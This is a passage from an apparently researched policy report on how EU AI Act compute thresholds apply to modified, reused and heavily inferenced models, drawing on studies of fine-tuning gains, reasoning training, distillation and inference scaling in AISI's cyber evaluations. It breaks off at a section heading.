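The duties that apply to a system depend on what it does. The chatbot's provider has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. If the company instead builds a tool for a sensitive area such as employment, the tool may count as high-risk. The high-risk rules, once they apply, require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The company that uses the tool, called the deployer, also has duties. None of these duties depend on training compute, so the same products built on a model a thousand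 times smaller would face the same rules.

The model rules do give companies that build systems some rights. Meta has to tell them what the model can and can't do, so that they can meet their own obligations. If they think a model's provider has broken the rules, they can complain to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the procedure.

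### When the developer has kept a model out of the EU

So far, the developer has been the first party to make the model available in the EU. Now suppose the American developer in the 2×10^26 example has never offered the model in Europe. It licenses the weights to a company in Singapore, which builds a chatbot and offers it in France. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the chatbot is. The American developer becomes the model's provider, even though it has no European customers.

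The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model there, including its use inside other companies' systems. If the Singapore company offers its chatbot in France anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

That company would take on every duty for a model with systemic risk without having changed any weights. It would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and publish a summary of training data that it has probably never seen. Some of this information could come only from the developer, which has little reason to help a customer that is breaking its licence.

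The Commission's interpretation stretches the definition of a provider, because the Singapore company neither developed the model nor had it developed. Without this interpretation, though, a developer could add a sentence to its licence, and Europeans could go on using the model with nobody responsible for it. That is a good practical reason for the rule, but a court might decide that the Act's wording doesn't allow it.

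The guidelines also leave a gap, because this rule covers only companies that build the model into a system. A company that offered the bare weights of an excluded model to European programmers through an API might not have built a system. The developer has excluded the EU and the hosting company didn't develop the model, so it is unclear whether anyone would be the provider.

### The 405B example, copied and served

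The 405B example doesn't raise that difficulty, because Meta itself released the weights publicly. The table shows different companies' obligations for the model if none of them modifies it.

| What the company does | Duties under the model rules | Duties under the system rules |
|---|---|---|
| Meta develops the model and publishes the weights | All those for a model with systemic risk, unless Meta rebuts the presumption | Only if Meta also offers or uses a system |
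| A repository stores the file for others to download | None | None for storing the file alone |
| A hosting company serves the model through an API | None | None for the bare model; possibly some if it adds an interface |
| A software company builds a chatbot on the model | None | Those of a system provider |
| An employer gives its staff access to the chatbot | None | Possibly those of a deployer |

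Meta released the model before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply. The entries for the other companies don't depend on how much they use the model. A hosting company that serves 46.8 trillion tokens performs as many operations as Meta did in pre-training, but has no obligations under the model rules.

There is a good argument for placing the duties on Meta alone. Every exact copy has the same weights, so the model's capabilities need testing only once, and Meta knows far more about how it trained the model than a hosting company does. If every host had to repeat the evaluation, the total cost would grow with the number of hosts, and regulators would learn little from the repeated tests.

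The argument is weaker for safeguards that are separate from the weights. A company running a model can filter prompts, watch for misuse and close the accounts of dangerous customers, but a copy of the weights includes none of these protections. If a hosting company offers the 405B example without these safeguards, Meta has to consider the resulting risk, because its duty extends to risks from the model's use, but only the hosting company can add them. The hosting company may also be the first to learn that a customer has used the model in a serious attack, yet the model rules require Meta to report the incident and don't require the hosting company to tell Meta.

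## 2023 to 2026: How much further training adds to an existing model

A company that only hosts the 405B example doesn't change its weights. If it trains them further, it can greatly improve the model in a field such as mathematics or programming, often with less than a tenth of the original compute. Making the model better at everything takes much more compute. Since 2023, researchers have tried to estimate how much capability a given amount of further training adds. Their estimates range from no gain to the equivalent of thousands of times the original compute, depending on the kind of training, the starting model and the test.

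### Expressing a gain as compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a reading test aren't comparable, so they converted each improvement into the amount of ordinary training that would have produced it. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain, and one calculates it as follows:

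1. Test a model trained with an amount of compute, C.
2. Apply the technique and test the model again.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a similar model would need to reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a fine-tune improved the 405B example as much as training it with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP would have done, the gain would be 5. Some of the techniques in the review, such as better prompts, involve no training. These are some of the ones that do:

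| Further training | Cost, as a share of original training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine (Toolformer) | 0.1% | Over 20 on maths and factual questions, none on translation |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | 10% | Over 67 on hard maths, about 5 on easier tests |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
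| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to coding puzzles | 0.04% | Over 22 on coding |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | 0.3% | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests |

Most of the gains in the review were equivalent to increasing the training compute more than 5 times, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. But a 20-fold gain on arithmetic is less valuable than actually training with 20 times the compute, which would improve the model at almost everything. Toolformer, for example, was no better at translation even though it had a translation tool.

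The largest estimates are the least reliable. A very high gain can mean that ordinary training hardly helps on a particular test, so even a small improvement looks equivalent to a vast amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 1,700 when they fitted a simple trend line to Minerva's results on hard maths, and 1.2 million when the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. They considered some of these estimates implausible.

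Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results for a few models at a time, so their estimates could be rough. For Orca, they needed the training compute of ChatGPT, which Orca roughly matched in performance. OpenAI had not published that figure, so they guessed that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 10. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up, concluded that there was too little data to make such forecasts and that someone needed to run experiments.

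### Estimates for fine-tuning, reuse and enlargement

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how developers could make existing models more capable while staying below a legal threshold. It estimates that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original training compute improves a model's performance by about 2%.

They did not get this figure from a fine-tuning experiment. They started from the data in the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. The error in those data varied by about 1%, so they reasoned that an improvement had to be about 2% to be distinguishable from chance. On the Chinchilla curve, as they used it, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. The compute needed for a 2% fall is therefore:

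0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

For the 405B example, the extra 14.4% would be about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on 2.2 trillion more tokens. That is over 2,000 times as many tokens as in the billion-token fine-tune.

The result depends on which curve is used. On Kaplan and colleagues' older curve, a 2% improvement takes about 50% more compute. More importantly, the calculation covers only more training of the original kind and averages the benefit over general text. A regulator can't use it to estimate how little training would make a model much better at one dangerous task. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general capabilities, but they acknowledge exceptions. One method, UL2R, greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

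They also estimated that reusing a model can cut the compute needed for a new one by up to about ten times. The evidence comes from several techniques:

- In distillation, one set of student models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, which is a saving of 2.5 times. The tenfold figure for Orca is Davidson and colleagues' midpoint.
- In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a new one, which may go on to surpass it. The new agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps.
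- In reincarnation, developers reuse earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning. This saved 10 to 15 times the compute when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times when the aim was to surpass it.

So tenfold is near the top of the range, and the results for reincarnation suggest that matching an existing model takes much less compute than surpassing it.

Enlarging a model means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing the training. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. If those percentages held at the EU's threshold, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model with between 2.4 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. However, the 76% comes from an image-recognition model, and the same technique saved about 60% on a small GPT-style language model. Another technique saved only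 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. All of these models are far smaller than the ones the laws regulate.

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the experiments behind their estimates of compute savings were not designed to measure those savings. The estimates can show that large savings are possible, but they are a weak basis for an exact legal cutoff.

### Reasoning training

Since late 2024, developers have made some of their biggest gains with reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. When the problem is in mathematics or programming, a computer can do the marking:

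1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, usually with long working.
2. A program compares each answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code to see if it passes a set of tests.
3. The training software adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

The developer repeats this over many problems. Nobody has to write example solutions, but the model has to generate a very large amount of text. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the resources used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The reasoning models' attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens each, and generating them took about eight times as long as learning from them.

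*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that the larger model's attempts took 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning, the weight updates 43.5% and the grading 12.7%. The EU might not count the grading, because the Commission excludes helper models that score answers. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that researchers report this breakdown as well as the total, since a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model, more attempts, more learning and better grading.

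Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the best-known comparison in a newsletter essay with writers from Google DeepMind. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model given reasoning training and run at a high reasoning setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, they scored 50% and 95%.

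Epoch AI estimates that the added training took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. It argues that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training. That is plausible, because 10% more compute lowers prediction error by only about half a percent on Kaplan and colleagues' curve.

But OpenAI has not said how much compute the reasoning training took, and Epoch AI acknowledges that o1 may not have started from GPT-4o. The comparison also mixes the effects of training and longer inference, since o1-high writes out much more reasoning before it answers. Some of the 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond therefore came from extra computation on each question, but the two scores aren't enough to determine how much.

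Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to write longer answers.

The effect of further training can depend heavily on how long the model's answers are allowed to be. *Budget Internalization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. On AIME problems, the trained model scored 41.3 percentage points higher than the original when both had 8,000 tokens, but 22.3 points lower when both had 64,000.

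The original model could apparently already solve many of the problems when allowed longer answers, and the training had largely taught it to work within the limit. Testing only at 8,000 tokens would therefore have greatly overestimated how much new ability the training had added. This result came from training on hard problems, while training on easier ones preserved the model's ability to benefit from longer answers.

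Reinforcement learning also produces large gains in programming. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on it for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, raising the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 58.4 to 72.6. It spent $0.9 million on the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, raising its score from 48.7 to 65.7. For comparison, Heim and Koessler estimated that training a model with 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million.

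Olmo 3 gained less from reinforcement learning, which added 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and 5 or 6 on tests of complex reasoning, compared with the previous stage of training. The developers had already fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning, so these figures exclude any gains from that fine-tuning.

### The share of compute spent after pre-training

The amount of later training varies widely. Post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 147,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, which started from V3's base model.

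Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026, is at the other extreme. After users found references in it to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute for Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5.

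| Model | Later training, relative to making the starting model | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | Chip-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.6% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | Chip-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 9% | Chip-hours |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | Compute, from Cursor's statement |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Compute, from a newsletter |

The two Olmo models share a base and differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they received. The figures for Composer are less certain than the others, because The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports Robinson's quarter as a share of the "pretraining", which is a different quantity. If the figures in the table are right, though, Cursor did far more training than Moonshot had, and its additions were many times the one-third of original compute that the Commission uses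 in its test for modified models.

The textbook's figure for R1, 5% of the chip-hours, is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of one-fifth for R1-Zero. The two figures may not cover exactly the same runs, but chips usually perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so 5% of the chip-hours should be less than 5% of the FLOP. If Epoch AI's estimate is too high, R1-Zero gained its 61 points with even less compute.

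Olmo 3 shows how much chip-hours and FLOP can differ as measures of training. Morrison and colleagues report that the 32B reasoning model was trained on about 18.7 billion tokens during reinforcement learning. Generating these tokens and training on them took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formulas. Training the base model took 1.12 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

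On this rough estimate, the later training used 9% as many chip-hours as training the base model but only about 0.3% as many operations, so it would barely count under a law that measures training in FLOP. One reason for the gap is that the chips updating the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for other chips to generate the attempts.

Epoch AI wrote in a 2025 essay that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It thought reasoning training could soon make up most of the training compute for frontier models. Cursor's Composer may already have passed that point, but Cursor didn't have to pay to pre-train the base model.

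### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can avoid much of the computation that reinforcement learning requires by training on the outputs of a model that has already been through it. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports average scores on six mathematics tests for several open-weight models with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the starting model, scored 29.1. A version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs from its R1 model scored 49.5. After another developer trained that version with 16,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, it scored 60.1.

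Distillation therefore accounted for about 20 of the 31 points. The table shows that the two methods can add to each other's gains, but it can't establish which gives the larger gain for the same compute, because different organisations trained the models for different purposes.

Distillation also helps explain why DeepSeek-V3 needed so little post-training. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from its R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours don't include training those teacher models. Epoch AI points out that a full account of a distilled model would include the teacher's training, which the EU's count leaves out.

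Generating the data can also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI puts the cost of generating synthetic data with GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25% of the pre-training budget, though it regards phi-4 as an extreme case. Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate data, compared with 1.5 million for all the final training runs. The data generation ran on a different kind of chip, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

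As Davidson and colleagues note, learning from a teacher can't improve the most capable models, which have no better model to learn from. It mostly spreads existing capabilities to smaller and cheaper models. That still matters to a regulator who wants to know how many organisations have a dangerous capability, not only when the first one gets it.

### Whether large gains need a strong base model

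The best controlled evidence comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose the game because small models can play it reasonably well, which let them repeat the whole training process many times. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best move. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

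The models that predicted human moves best after pre-training also solved the most puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of up to 0.99 between the two rankings. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Starting reinforcement learning from a weakly trained model gave poor results, even though it left more compute for that stage.

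The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. Shen and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter language model on mathematics at 14 points during its pre-training and found a similar link between pre-training and later gains.

The largest budget in the chess projections was 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, so the exact percentages may not carry over to frontier models. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which pre-training gets the largest share of an ideal budget, and better pre-training justifies spending a larger share on reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that reinforcement learning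 worked better after Cursor lowered its model's prediction error with more pre-training.

Large gains seem to need a strong base model, but the developer who makes them doesn't need to have trained it. Once someone publishes the weights, anyone can start from them and spend their entire budget on later training. Cursor has done this twice, building Composer 2.5 on the same version of Kimi K2.5 as an earlier model. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, which suggests that it sees limits to improving the same base.

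A strong base model can also be below the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Adding another fifth for reasoning training, as Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, would bring the total to about 7.6 × 10^24. The model might then be far better at mathematics but would still be below the threshold.

### Why a gain in capability is different from a change in risk

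Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Shen and colleagues found some of both. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Training clearly improved the models' success on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models hardly improved and some got slightly worse.

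The textbook argues that only light post-training can now be described as merely drawing out existing abilities. Reliability can matter as much as new ability for the risk of misuse. A model that is right the first time adds little for someone who can easily check 16 answers, but a lot for someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

None of the scores in this section measure danger directly. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways later improvements could increase risk. A model could become better at most things, including harmful ones, or it could improve in one narrow and dangerous field. They suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, because many people could improve it cheaply afterward. The follow-up to their review recommends testing dangerous capabilities directly instead of inferring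 them from an average gain.

Risk can also rise without any gain in capability, because even modest fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can also make a model safer, for example by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Suppose two companies each fine-tune the 405B example on a billion tokens, one to translate contracts and the other to find security flaws in software. Both use the same tiny amount of compute, but the second company has a much stronger reason to repeat the safety tests.

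## 2024 to 2026: What running a finished model adds

A company can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. It can use more computation on each task by letting the model reason for longer, make several attempts, or work with tools such as a program that runs its code. The model can then succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail. The company can also run more copies at once on separate tasks, which gets more work done but doesn't improve the results of each task.

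Neither practice counts toward the thresholds in Order 14110, the AI Act or California's vetoed 2024 bill, as Pistillo and Villalobos read them.

### How inference can replace training

Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 1% of its attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If an automatic test can pick out the program that works, the user gets roughly what a much better model would have produced on the first try. Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of finding the correct answer and a person or a test can identify it.

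Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for most capabilities, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request lets a model match one trained with about 100 times more compute. Beyond that, more inference usually doesn't improve performance. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

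Take the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, which needed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training and is therefore below the EU threshold:

1. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP.
2. The user allows a thousand times as much, or 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. That pays for a million tokens of reasoning, or a thousand separate attempts.
3. If this is worth 100 times the training compute, the answer should be about as good as one from a model trained with 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

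That is 63 times the EU threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler used for training, the long answer would cost about ten cents, and training the larger model would cost over $400 million. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the answer would actually cost more than that, but still far less than the training.

The smaller model's compute advantage shrinks with use, however. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that the compute needed for each token grows with the square root of training compute, so the larger model would have ten times the parameters and would need 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP for an ordinary answer. The smaller model needs a hundred times that to match it. After about 4.5 billion answers, it would have used as much compute as its developer saved on training. A hundred million people asking one hard question a day would reach that total in 45 days. Pistillo and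 Villalobos therefore think the loophole may matter less than expected, because it is a poor way to run a popular service. It would still work for someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as ten on how to break into a power company.

These exchange rates are rough. The original estimates, from Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), predate today's reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, they declined to give precise figures for the general case because techniques and subjects vary so much. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that each technique saves about a factor of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate the rates with two tests. On a maths test, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. On a coding test, a thousandfold increase in inference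 saved more than a hundredfold in training. In their worked example, they also mistakenly count an increase in inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as a thousandfold, when it is ten-thousandfold.

### What the UK's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since measured how performance changes with the inference budget. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests with the security company Irregular that let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

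An attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Processing 50 million tokens with the 405B model in the example would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about a millionth of its training compute.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gains by the length of task a model can handle, based on how long a skilled person would need. For hacking tasks that frontier models completed 80% of the time, this length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, the same sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings, would take about 13 months of new models.

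The smaller a test's token budget, the shorter the tasks a model can complete within it, so a small budget can hide the model's ability to do longer ones. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

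In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried larger budgets in other fields too. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests. The table shows how much the models' average scores rose when the budget exceeded the most that evaluators usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
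|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. Models gained little on the two programming tests partly because the usual budgets were already so large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench the usual budget was small, yet every model levelled off within it. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running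 code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

McFadyen and colleagues found the least sign of levelling off on TerminalBench and on AISI's set of short hacking tasks. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the hacking tasks at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Of the two that had levelled off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably too weak to get further, while its much newer Mythos Preview probably had little room to improve because it had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore reflect the limits of the test as well as those of the model. AISI had found an earlier version of Mythos Preview still improving at the limit.

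All these scores somewhat overstate what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. A hacker gets similar feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked, but someone following a model's advice on a chemical synthesis may not know the advice is wrong until the synthesis fails.

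How the budget is divided also matters. Splitting it among ten separate attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

### How many copies a cluster can run

Running more copies is simpler to analyse. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats twice as many copies as producing twice the output, which is reasonable when the tasks are separate. The inference formula then gives the number of copies:

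Copies = operations per second ÷ (2 × parameters × tokens per second per copy)

For illustration, we assume chips average 10% of their peak speed when generating text and each copy produces 50 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read. The table compares a hosting company that serves the 405B example on 1,000 A100 chips with a developer that serves the one-trillion-parameter version of the 2×10^26 example. The developer's cluster has a peak of 10^20 operations per second, the size at which Order 14110 required a report.

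| | Hosting company | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (A100 or equivalent) | 1,000 | About 320,000 |
| Operations per second, at 10% of peak | 3.1 × 10^16 | 10^19 |
| FLOP per token | 8.1 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Copies at work | About 770 | 100,000 |
| FLOP in a year of serving | 9.8 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Share of the original training compute | 2.6% | 160% |

A "copy" here means one stream of work. The hosting company's chips can hold the 810-gigabyte file fewer than 100 times over, but each loaded file can serve several conversations at once.

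If the developer's chips averaged 40% of their peak during training, training would have taken the cluster about 58 days. A year of serving the model on the same machines then takes more computation than training did. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four to one between inference and training compute and predicts that inference's share will grow.

Industry-wide estimates are much larger. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* divided the tokens AI systems process in a day by the tokens a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. The result was about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks AI can already do. An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* is based on memory, which running models also requires. It finds that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could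 run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so the same hardware supports more agents than before.

More copies raise the scale of harm without raising the model's ability. A hundred thousand copies can write a hundred thousand fraudulent emails at once, but if one copy can't design a pathogen, the others working separately can't either. If they all work on the same problem, the gains from repeated attempts described in the previous section apply. Running more copies and spending more computation on each task also compete for the same chips. If each task needs a thousand times the usual computation, the developer's 100,000 copies can complete only as many tasks as 100 normally would.

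### Ord's case against training thresholds

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described the consequences for regulation. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. By his rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, which puts the example at 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, slightly less than 10^27. His rate is close to Pistillo and Villalobos's, but both rely on Villalobos and Atkinson's work, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Outside mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos would expect the gains in Ord's example to stop at about 10^26.

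Ord thinks that including inference in the threshold would create a new problem, because a rule meant to regulate dangerous objects would also depend on how people use them. The same 70-billion-parameter model could be above the threshold for a customer who pays for a million tokens of reasoning and below it for one who pays for a thousand. Ord also considers a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, which would at least depend only on the model.

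Ord acknowledged that many techniques reach plateaus that no amount of extra inference can exceed, and that getting past them takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to use most of it. But Ord thought companies were making quick progress on this. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, with scores still rising.

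By October 2025, Ord had softened his claim that inference was "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds. The revised version of his paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), describes inference as complicating the strategy. He added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because the models trained with the most compute can also use extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still rely on a lot of training compute.

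Ord also thinks heavy inference makes stolen or published weights somewhat less valuable. Someone who gets the weights for free avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer, and for a large service those payments would be most of the cost. He notes that this doesn't protect against a thief who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical weapon.

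Inference during training has a different effect, because it can improve the weights themselves. A developer can run a model for a long time on each problem, train a new model to give the same answers immediately, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible positions, and then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days it reached a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network still rated 3,055, which is professional level. Anyone with a copy of the weights could therefore get much of the benefit of the search without running it.

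The EU counts this kind of inference as training compute, so using it moves a model closer to the threshold. But the Act requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market, and Ord worries that a company could greatly improve a model internally before anyone outside knew. He says it is unclear whether the method will work for language models, and as of October 2025 he had not seen a developer succeed with it.

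### Testing the "inference gap"

*The Inference Gap*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further than Ord's revised version. In the accompanying slides, Caparelli Piochi argues that the way companies deploy models has overtaken regulation based on training. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which he says took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

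The compute figure is about right. Training V3, R1's base model, took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed. Adding a fifth for reasoning training, at the high end of the estimates, brings the total to 4.8 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. R1 is therefore good evidence that a model below the threshold can match one of the strongest models of its time.

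R1 is weaker evidence about inference. It writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, but DeepSeek first changed its weights with reinforcement learning to make that reasoning useful. Isolating the effect of inference would require giving V3 the same number of tokens without the extra training and comparing the results. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much training R1's longer answers replaced. The slides' other example, that smaller models with extended reasoning can beat models fourteen times larger, is more relevant. But if both models trained on the same amount of data, it shows only a fourteenfold reduction in training compute.

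Caparelli Piochi also argues that the problem grows when models work as agents, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, and total inference can far exceed the training compute. Inference can exceed training compute across a whole service, but not in any realistic single task. The 405B model in the example would have to complete almost a million tasks of 50 million tokens each to match its training compute. Most of those tasks would be unrelated, so their combined compute is a poor measure of what the model can do for any one user.

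His criticism of safety tests holds up better. He argues that testing a model at one inference budget can't show what it will do when someone later runs it at a larger one, and AISI's results support this. But the claim in the paper's abstract that existing frameworks don't address such gaps goes too far. Ord points out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties, requires them to account for inference compute. This helps with models already above the threshold, but the developer of a model below it has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model.

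### Whether the base model still has to be large

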